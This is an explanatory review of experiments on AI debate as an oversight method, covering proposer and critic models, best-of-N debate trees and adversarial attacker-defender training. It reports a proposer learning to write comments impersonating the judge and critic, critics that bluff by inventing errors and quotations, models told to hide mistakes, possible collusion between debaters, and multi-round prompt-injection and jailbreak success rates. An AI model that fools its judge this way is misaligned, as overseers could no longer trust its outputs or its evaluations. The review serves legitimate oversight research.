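Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its responses contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote with unearned authority, took shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of checking them.

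In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer observed that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile and answered $2^7 = 128$. It then added a passage in which the critic, called Bob in the prompts, "can't find flaws", and another in which the judge easily follows every step.

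The answer ignores what can happen to letter 9. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, the secretary may type letter 9 at any of $k + 1$ points in the order, or may have typed it before lunch. The correct total is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The judge restated the proposer's argument and accepted 128.

Tricks like these work on almost any problem, while mathematical skill has to suit the particular problem, and Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of this difference. When the answer key supplied the rewards, the proposer scored much higher on the problems it had practised than on new ones. When the judge supplied them, the proposer's rewards were nearly as high on new problems as on practised ones. The contrast was even larger when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. They warn that a few tasks with an easily fooled judge could therefore teach a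 model habits that it uses everywhere.

### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, because conceding earned it almost no reward. This happened even though its standard instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions. Instructions that asked for the strongest possible case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

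Some of the criticism was sound. The critic learned to point out the proposer's skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found these objections convincing. In one case, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach that limit. The critic replied that at the limit, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer.

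The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. This sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. Even a minority of votes adds to its reward, so training would tend to reinforce the habit.

Other objections were bluffs. After one correct solution to a problem about logarithms, the critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself in handling the case where the first term is zero. The proposer had checked that case separately and correctly ruled it out. The judge rechecked the algebra and kept its verdict, but it took a long answer to deal with the short objection.

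### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible text, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed, as one would expect if right and wrong answers both lost nearly every vote.

They think the critic has the advantage because it moves second. It can read the solution and then look for the objection most likely to work against it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection. This usefully forces the proposer to be thorough, but it also gives the critic many chances to find an objection the judge will believe.

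Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when a critique exceeded the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits produced similar accuracy and kept training stable. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated debates, but the proposer's accuracy did not drop. Limits above 150 words remain untested.

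A word limit stops one kind of judge hacking without making the critic honest. It may also exclude good criticism. The objection about the three solutions fits into 100 words, but an explanation of an error that depends on several earlier steps might not. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge this drawback and describe many of the surviving critiques as "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge". Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic will probably hack the judge unless the designers restrict it.

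### A weaker judge and one rebuttal

A judge that can solve most of the problems itself doesn't depend much on the debate. To make the judge more dependent, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. They then compared training with no critic, with one critique, and with one critique followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. One critique slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. The proposer's accuracy on the test problems was lowest without a critic, higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the proposer came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already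 staying accurate.

The arguments did not become more honest. When the exchange ended with the critique, the critic mainly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. When the proposer could reply, it used bold text, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer exchanges.

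One of these debates was about two numbers, $x$ and $y$, for which $y$ is three quarters of $x$ and $x^y = y^x$. The proposer solved the problem correctly. The critic named no error but implied there was one by asking the judge to look closely at a derivative. In its rebuttal, the proposer confirmed that the derivative was standard and explained what it was for, and the judge accepted the answer. This shows how a rebuttal can counter a vague accusation, though the judge might have accepted the answer without the rebuttal.

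### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could override bad instructions. They told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its working and give a wrong final answer. At first it mostly obeyed, though not always subtly. In one solution it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. In another it showed that its own method found no solution, and then gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. (The judge rejected this, but only after wrongly recalling that 1,024 was the published answer to a well-known problem.)

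As training went on, the proposer stopped following these instructions and simply solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, with or without a critic. A correct solution is probably easier to defend than a deliberate mistake, so ignoring the instructions made it easier to win votes. Even so, the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable with the critic than without it.

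In a further test with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The proposer reached about the same peak accuracy, but the verdicts were less reliable. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training.

The critic's rewards may explain why. When a solution is wrong, the critic loses votes by following the instruction to defend it, so training discourages it from doing so. When a solution is right, the reward favors following the instruction to invent a flaw. Training could therefore teach the critic to ignore only the first instruction.

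Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a learned tendency to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win. Two models that already shared an aim could cooperate to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't collude in this way and use debate to keep them from learning to.

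### Whether the debaters became more skilled

The critic's average reward stopped changing fairly early, but in self-play a steady reward doesn't mean that learning has stopped. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model throughout one run and matched copies from different points, which they call cross-play. Each proposer met the critic from its own stage and critics from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later.

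Later versions of the proposer won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of the critic won more often against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently. The proposer's accuracy on the test problems also levelled off at about 40%. The researchers saw no clear cycles in which a player lost to an opponent it had previously learned to beat.

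Both players became better at winning for a while. Part of the proposer's improvement was real skill, because it solved more problems correctly according to the answer key. The critic's improvement is harder to interpret, since a critic can win more votes by finding more errors or by bluffing better. The measurements show only that the harm from bluffing can't have outweighed the benefit of good objections, because the verdicts stayed about as accurate as before.

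The cross-play test also paired only opponents from nearby stages of the same run. A critic from the end of training never faced a proposer from the beginning, so the test could have missed a slow cycle or a gradual loss of old skills. The proposer never faced critics from outside the run either. Its solutions became harder for the critic it trained with to attack within 100 words, but they may not be harder for a different critic to attack.

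Another experiment suggests that the critic was capable of more. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The same model could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but had difficulty convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

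### Why the two experiments disagree about judge hacking

The Qwen critic made the judge less accurate, while the Gemini critic helped it stay accurate. Kenton and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how hard the task was for each model. Before training, the Qwen model could solve most of the MATH questions and recognise correct solutions, which they think is why the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

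On an easy task, a critic rewarded only for rejections soon runs out of real errors to report. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, it can report five real errors, and after that it can raise its reward only by attacking correct work. In the Gemini experiment, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so the critic could keep gaining reward by finding real errors.

The models and the training also differed. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and trained all of the policy's weights. Their normal judge could reason privately through the algebra before voting, and it voted eight times. When they weakened the judge, their critic began bluffing, much as the Qwen critic had against the small Llama judge.

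The word limit probably matters at least as much as these differences, because removing it was enough to make the Gemini critic win almost everything. The Qwen critic could write several times as much. But no experiment has varied task difficulty, judge strength and critique length separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

In both experiments, the proposer's answers improved even when the critic was dishonest. That is enough if the goal is only a better proposer. But the same training taught the critic to object regardless of the truth, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to check answers later.

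### What checkable mathematics cannot show

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because an answer key let them see reward hacking as it happened. Debate would be most useful on tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents, doing open-ended research or weighing competing values. On those tasks, a judge can't check a doubtful claim by redoing the calculation. Persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones, and the critic's habit of quibbling about wording could be more effective where the wording is open to dispute.

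Mathematics may also have made the judge's job harder. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Even after the critic pointed out a real flaw, the judge had to work out the answer for itself. In the theory of debate, by contrast, finding one false step is enough to decide the debate. A task that rewards sound reasoning might suit a critic better, and it would not reward a proposer for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning.

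The researchers also used the answer key to design the training. By checking answers against it, they found that accuracy collapsed when critiques could be any length, but not when they were limited to 150 words. Without a key, they would have had only the rewards and the transcripts, and rewards can look good while the answers get worse. It is unknown whether a limit that works for competition problems would also work for legal analysis or a research plan, and there would be no simple way to check.

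Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose substituting a more powerful model for the answer key on such tasks, with smaller models as the debaters and the training judge. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge but miss any that fool both, and models from the same family are likely to share some blind spots.

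## Whether longer debates are harder to exploit

Training changes the proposer and the critic together, so it is hard to tell how much each turn of a debate contributes. Each variation also needs another training run, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers can test added turns with less compute by leaving the models unchanged and selecting the answers that win the debate.

### Best-of-N selection

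In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same question and a program keeps the one the judge scores highest. Like training on the judge's verdicts, this favours answers that score well, even when the judge is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger N can make it easier to find answers that exploit the judge's errors.

Suppose a model has written ten answers, and the judge's favourite is wrong. The program draws from these answers at random, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. It therefore keeps the favourite if it draws that answer at least once. The chance of this is 10% with one draw, $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ with two, and $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$ with ten.

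Now suppose that the next six answers in the judge's ranking are right and the last three are wrong. The program keeps a right answer if it misses the favourite and draws at least one of the six, which has probability

$$0.9^n - 0.3^n$$

for $n$ draws. That is 60% for one draw, 72% for two and 35% for ten. A little selection helps because most of the ranking is sound, but more selection hurts because the one bad mistake is at the top. If a critic exposed the favourite's error and moved it to the bottom of the ranking, the program would keep a right answer 84% of the time with two draws and almost always with ten.

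Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall on a larger scale. They treated the scores of one large model as the truth, trained smaller models to predict its preferences, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. With best-of-N selection, the true score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

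where $d$ measures how far selection moves the output away from the model's ordinary answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls.

Reinforcement learning produced a relation between the judged score and the true score similar to that of best-of-N, though the true score peaked higher. This similarity is the main reason to use best-of-N as a stand-in for training.

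A better judge can withstand more selection, but improving a judge through training takes much more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the gain over a model's ordinary answers grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model and $K$ is the limit on $d^2$. Doubling the amount of useful optimisation therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

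Best-of-N is a much weaker optimiser than a long training run. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that, for writing programs that draw pictures, best-of-N would need about a million samples to match the gains from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, whereas the proposer in the previous section did so when it impersonated the judge.

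### Fifty solutions, fifty critiques and twenty rebuttals

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, used this kind of selection to test each turn of a debate separately. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both proposer and critic, with its private reasoning turned off, and Qwen3.6 35B judged. They repeated the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges.

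The 28 questions were of three kinds:

- programming problems from LiveCodeBench
- puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2
- theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof

The researchers kept only questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts, so that there was room to improve. For each question, they built a tree of possible debates:

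1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution. Its instructions forbid it to concede that the solution is right.
3. The proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique and may not concede either.
4. The judge reads each complete debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability that it gives to "yes".

The program then works backwards. For each critique, it either averages the scores over the rebuttals or favours the rebuttals that raise the score. For each solution, it either averages over the critiques or favours those that lower the score. Finally, it applies best-of-N to the solutions. Because all the debates already exist, the researchers could strengthen one player's selection and leave the other's unchanged. They measured how often the selected solution was correct, the equivalent of a trained proposer's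 accuracy.

### What each turn added

Without a critic, selection on the programming problems raised the judge's score but made the chosen solutions less accurate. On the ARC puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selection with a weak judge doesn't always reduce accuracy.

Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. On the programming problems and the Lean proofs, it reduced judge hacking. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and more of the selected ones were correct.

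Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the ARC puzzles. But on the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept the proposer's solution. Gould and colleagues found broadly the same effects with several debaters and judges.

The problem with Lean may be that the judge has to predict whether a proof will pass without running the checker. A proposer can insist that a theorem exists in Lean's library or that a command finishes the proof, and the judge has no way to check. In a dispute about a program, the judge can at least work through a small example by hand. The researchers did not test this explanation.

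A debate also contains more text than a lone solution, and the extra computation might explain the gain. As a control, the researchers let Sonnet reason before answering, with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest transcript with a critique and a rebuttal. This improved its solutions on all three tasks. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the ARC puzzles, but longer thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

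That control matches the length of one debate but not the cost of the whole tree. The tree has about 52,500 responses per question and cost roughly $500 to generate. A proposer with the same budget could have written many more solutions or thought much longer about each.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict made little difference on the programming problems, except that it helped the proposer when there was no critic. So text from the stronger debaters seems to have helped more than extra reasoning by the weaker judge. A further test used 30 randomly chosen questions, excluding those that Sonnet always or never got right. The results were similar overall, but rebuttals helped more on the ARC puzzles.

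The evidence is still limited. The main set had only 28 questions, ten of them about programming. When the program makes ten draws from 50 solutions, it picks one of the judge's five favourites 65% of the time, so each question's result depends mostly on a few solutions.

The longest debate had three turns: a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. Adding a fourth turn with 20 alternatives would multiply the cost by about 20, to around $10,000 per question. Gould and colleagues conclude that deeper debates are more robust to judge hacking, but they have shown this only for the increase from one turn to three, and only on some tasks.

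### Harsher critics

The researchers also made the critic stronger by favouring critiques that lowered the judge's score, but this produced no detectable gain in accuracy over simply having a critic. Favouring the most successful rebuttals made no detectable difference either.

Results varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, a more strongly selected critic helped, usually because it was more likely to give an input on which the program failed. On another problem, it made the result worse. Even the strongest critique there included no failing input, and both of its worked examples showed the program giving the right result.

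One of the successes is less impressive than it looks. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting at the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer. A weak critique calculated six steps for a star with two arms, each one step long. The formula also gives six, so the critique found no error, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger critique calculated four steps for the same star, which brought the judge's score down to zero.

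Gould and colleagues describe the second critique as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on this star. But both critiques miscalculated the correct answer, which is five: one step to the first end, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other end. Selection favoured the second critique because its wrong answer happened to disagree with the formula. The program was in fact wrong here, but selection could equally favour a mistaken attack on a correct program.

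Even the critic without selection was stronger than a single critique would be, because the program averaged the judge's score over all 50 critiques of each solution. In a follow-up comment on the study, one of the researchers reported that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while searching for the harshest critique had almost none, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of adding a critic may therefore depend on having many critiques of each solution, so using it to produce training rewards would take a lot of compute.

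Training a critic may still be useful despite these results. A frozen critic did not help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, perhaps because a proposer that trains for thousands of steps can learn what a fixed critic misses. A proposer has little chance to learn this under best-of-20. Gould and colleagues suggest that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one, and their experiments mostly stopped before that point.

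### When another turn helps

When debaters aren't trained or selected to win, most of the benefit usually comes from the first exchange. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models debate whether another model's response was unsafe. It measured the judge's agreement with reference labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

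| Rounds of debate | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the total gain, and the small decline after the third round could be noise. In the essay-marking debates in *MADRAG* (2026), however, a second round sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. In these debates, an advocate argued for the essay, a sceptic replied, and a judge scored it. Agreement may have fallen because the longer transcripts were wordier and contained more contradictions.

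Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals when the debaters were untrained, but Kenton and colleagues found that one rebuttal helped when they used a weakened judge's verdicts as the training reward. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that longer debates slowed the correction of debaters instructed to underperform.

The experiments might disagree about rebuttals partly because they measured different things, although this is an untested inference. Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, while selection and training also respond to score changes too small to alter a verdict. Suppose the critic invents a flaw in a right solution, and the judge then scores that solution 0.6 and a wrong one 0.7. A rebuttal exposes the invention and raises the right solution to 0.8, but leaves the wrong one at 0.7. The judge accepts both solutions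 before and after the rebuttal, so its verdicts are no more accurate. But best-of-N now picks the right solution, and training would now favour it too.

The critics' instructions and rewards probably matter as well. In Elasky and colleagues' study, critics were free to agree, so they made few false accusations for a rebuttal to answer. In the other two studies, critics regularly attacked correct solutions too, so the proposer had more to gain from replying.

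Judge strength is a less complete explanation. It fits the training experiments but not all of the tree experiments. In those, letting the judge reason on the programming problems barely changed the results for debates with a rebuttal.

Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 selection to make their debaters more persuasive, but longer debates still didn't help their model judges. Later rounds may have added little once both sides had used their best quotations from the hidden story.

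A direct test would build the same tree of debates twice, once with critics that are allowed to concede and once with critics that are not. If rebuttals help mainly by answering invented objections, most of their benefit should disappear when critics are allowed to concede.

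## Whether defences improve from one contest to the next

Adding turns to a debate does not change the debaters themselves. Several researchers make the stronger claim that agents get better at defending themselves when they argue or compete repeatedly. Bricman and colleagues hoped for this from DebateGPT in 2023. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train an attacking model against a defending one in *MAGIC*, and write in a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML that "through repeated interaction, both sides improve". Jaques (2025) makes a similar claim about self-play in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, and reports 95% fewer harmful outputs with a 5% increase in refusals. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RvB* that repeated attacks force a defender to learn "fundamental defensive principles".

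Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, make the claim about actual arguments. Their agents debate questions on which better reasoning could defeat any position. Each agent keeps a structured record of its claims, evidence and assumptions, rates the strength of each item between 0 and 1, and revises the record after every exchange. The paper describes a cycle in which "weak arguments are culled, surviving arguments are strengthened".

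Their overall score for a position can rise without any such improvement, however. With $n$ claims of average strength $\bar s$, the default score is

$$s = \bar s \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Three claims with an average strength of 0.8 give a score of 0.60. Adding three more of the same strength raises it to 0.69, even if no opponent has challenged the new ones. Each agent also gets feedback on which changes would raise its score most. A score may therefore rise simply because the position has become more elaborate.

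A gain can last beyond a single debate only if the agent keeps past exchanges in memory or its weights change. Researchers can change the weights by training the agent on records of debates or by training it alongside an attacker.

### What a memory of past debates teaches

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from a record of earlier debates. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, joined two GPT-5-nano agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The GPT-5-nano agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with an invented word. If the newcomer's message broke the rule, they answered "No response." and withheld their reasoning. Nobody told the newcomer the rule, but it had a record of the last ten debates, with examples of messages that followed the rule.

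Even with the record, the newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30%, well below its accuracy when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using a much stronger model, such as Claude Sonnet, with the same kind of record didn't solve the problem.

Adding a separate component to work out the rule and edit the newcomer's messages helped considerably, but this component also copied habits unrelated to the rule. If one of the established agents used a particular symbol, the newcomer often started using it too. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer kept copying them, and both its accuracy and rule-following fell sharply.

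A debater that reviews its defeats has to work out which part of the exchange made it lose. Learning an arbitrary social rule involves a similar problem, although it differs from learning to defend an answer.

*RedDebate* avoids much of this problem because its memory holds written explanations of what went wrong. Asad and colleagues found that debate alone reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and that adding long-term memory raised this to more than 23.5%. Some of the extra gain may come from new requests resembling old ones, since the memory retrieves lessons from similar prompts. The requests are also fixed, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the agents' defences.

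### Training on records of debates

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) use debates to train a model without an answer key. Several agents debate a question for up to five rounds, and the program records the answer they agree on, or the majority answer if they still disagree. Reinforcement learning then rewards one model mainly for giving that answer on its own, with smaller rewards for brevity and correct formatting. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the group, and the cycle can repeat.

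Srivastava and colleagues tested six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on GSM-Plus, a harder version of a well-known set of school word problems. The original models averaged 57.6% alone and 64.1% in three-agent debates. After one cycle of training, they averaged 66.5% alone. On average, the trained models alone therefore did better than the original models in debate, with much less computation. These scores don't show whether the models became better debaters, and training didn't reward them for defending a position.

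It is also unclear how much the debate itself contributed. In one test of three models, training on all the questions worked better than training only on those that had led to at least one round of debate, by 4.4 points on average. The full set was larger, which probably helped, but it also included questions on which all the debaters had agreed from the start, so some of the improvement may come from learning the group's consensus. Training another copy on plain majority votes would help separate this from the effect of debate.

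The gains carried over to other benchmarks, though less strongly than the 5.8-point average in the paper's summary suggests. Models trained on the easier word problems gained an average of 5.1 points on GSM-Plus, 2.5 on hard science questions, and 1.7 on both easy science and common-sense questions.

A second round of training added at most 0.8 points and often reduced accuracy. The smallest model gained 13.9 points on GSM-Plus in the first round and lost 2.8 in the second. Srivastava and colleagues attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. Making the small models' outputs less random during training reduced the damage, because the models then stayed closer to their earlier versions.

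In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to handle disagreement. In their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the model first answers a mathematics problem eight times. In the more successful version, the program then picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shows them to the model in random order, and asks for a final answer. An answer key determines the rewards for the first and final answers, so the model practises both solving problems and choosing between conflicting solutions.

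The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The figures are averages over four sets of competition problems. The debates had five agents and one exchange.

| Model | Training | Alone | Vote among five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Self-debate | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Ordinary | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
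| Qwen3 4B | Self-debate | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Self-debate training improved all three models, both alone and in debate. The largest model scored slightly lower with debate than with voting after ordinary training, but 4.9 points higher after self-debate training. Part of the improvement may come from extra practice, because self-debate training generates up to twice as many answers to each training problem. Voting also remains a strong alternative when more compute is available. The largest self-debate model scored 65.0% by voting among 32 answers on three of the sets and four answers on the other, compared with 61.6% in a debate that used ten answers.

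As the number of rounds increased, debate accuracy rose and then fell on three of the four sets, with or without self-debate training. Liu and colleagues explain this by extending the counting model of Choi, Zhu and Li. In the original model, an agent that starts with three of its five counts for the right answer still has an expected belief of 0.6 in that answer after reading three peers' answers. In the extended model, the agent also checks the arguments and adds counts of its own.

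Suppose it adds two counts. If its checking is no better than its existing belief, 1.2 of them go to the right answer on average and nothing changes. If training raises this to 1.6, the expected belief becomes

$$\frac{3 + 1.8 + 1.6}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.64$$

The same advantage of 0.4 counts adds only about 0.027 in the next round and 0.02 in the one after, because the agent already has more counts. As in other debates where agents share answers, their answers also become more alike, so the final vote helps less. Better checking can therefore make the early rounds more useful, but it doesn't remove the limit on later ones.

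The peers in these experiments were copies of the same model trying to solve the problem. The results show that training can improve how a model responds to honest disagreement, but they don't show how it would respond to a participant trying to mislead it.

### Training against an attacker

In *MAGIC* and *RvB*, an attacker tries to cause a harmful result and a defender tries to prevent it. Neither has to establish which of two answers is correct, so success in these contests doesn't show that a model has become better at defending a true claim.

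In *MAGIC*, the attacker and the defender are separate models, and training changes both of them:

1. The researchers train the attacker on examples of disguised requests, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to help.
2. They freeze the attacker and train the defender to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.
3. They freeze the defender and train the attacker to find requests that the defender handles badly.
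4. They repeat the second and third steps.

Half of the training requests are harmless, and another model labels each response as safe or unsafe and as a refusal or not. Wen and colleagues compare this setup with Self-RedTeam, the method from *Chasing Moving Targets*, which uses one set of weights for both roles. They argue that sharing weights makes the opposing goals interfere with each other.

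In *RvB*, the system that the defender protects changes from round to round, while the model weights stay the same and the attacker and defender start afresh each time. In one experiment, the attacker tries to get harmful requests past a filter, and the defender studies the successful attempts and adds rules to the filter. In another, the attacker looks for security flaws in a pharmacy management program, and the defender repairs the code.

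Both methods blocked many more attacks than before. *MAGIC* cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests against Qwen2.5 7B from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest, a standard safety test. The model still answered 96.8% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, down from 99.2% before training. The 14-billion-parameter version lost more usefulness. The share of harmless requests it failed to answer rose from 0% to 5.6% on one test and from 6.4% to 11.2% on another.

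With *RvB*, the filter blocked none of the attacker's attempts at first and 45% after four rounds. The average number of turns a successful attack needed rose from 1.5 to about 11. Huang and colleagues report that the filter still blocked very few harmless requests. In the pharmacy experiment, the defender fixed 90% of the flaws in five rounds without breaking the program, whereas a comparison system with cooperating agents disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases. There were only ten flaws, so each one changes the success rate by ten points.

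The rising success rate in *RvB* is easier to interpret than a win rate in self-play. The attacker in *RvB* adapts to the current filter but has the same basic abilities in every round, so the filter must have become harder for that attacker to get past. In self-play, where both sides are learning, a defender can win more often because it has specialised against its training partner, or because its partner has stopped finding new attacks.

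### Tests against other opponents

Wen and colleagues also tested their defender against five automated attack programs not used in its training. The programs' average success rate against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 55.0% to 30.3%, so what the defender learned also worked against attackers other than its training partner. But the most effective program still succeeded 54.7% of the time, far above the 2.3% on WildGuardTest.

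The improvement was smaller still when attackers could continue over several turns. An attacker had ten strategies for each harmful request, and Wen and colleagues counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%, so someone willing to keep trying would still succeed in most cases. The rate for individual attempts fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

Wen and colleagues prove that a defender at the equilibrium of their game would always respond safely. Because the defender can always refuse, an optimal defender never gives a response that scores worse than a refusal, as an unsafe response would. But training only approximates this equilibrium, and the results over several turns show how far the trained model was from it.

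To look for specialisation over time, they also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. The attacker improved early on, the defender soon caught up, and the results then stabilised. They interpret this as a sign of equilibrium, but it could also mean that this attacker had stopped finding new attacks. They acknowledge that the attacks it finds depend heavily on its initial examples and its size. Cross-play results for Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debaters levelled off similarly.

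In *RvB*, each new version of the filter blocked more of the attacks from every earlier round than the version before it, so adding rules didn't make it lose older defences. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the final filter blocked 99% of attacks from JailbreakBench and all of those from AdvBench, compared with 45% of those from the live attacker. However, the initial filter had already blocked 96% of the JailbreakBench attacks. These benchmarks left little room to measure improvement, and their attacks didn't adapt to the filter.

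### Fifteen rounds against a defender with no memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) shows how misleading a test with one attempt can be. In its 21 scenarios, a model (the defender) does a job such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and an attacker controls some of the text the model reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can see how the defender responded in earlier ones, but the defender starts each round with no memory of them.

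| Defender | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These revised figures are slightly lower than those in Jain and colleagues' ICML abstract. Success rates were still rising at round 15, so a more persistent attacker may succeed more often than even the final figures suggest.

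More attempts alone could explain much of this increase. A defender that fails 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in 15 independent attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore gave some attackers 15 attempts with no record of their earlier attempts or the defender's replies. On three scenarios, these attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers that could see this record won 13 of 36. In these scenarios, the attackers succeeded by learning from the defender's responses.

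Memory also helped defenders. In another test on three scenarios, attackers won 57.4% of battles against defenders with no memory and 31.5% against defenders that remembered the earlier rounds. When the researchers adapted the attackers' instructions to a continuing conversation, attackers won only 14.8% of battles against defenders with memory. Each condition had only 54 battles, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

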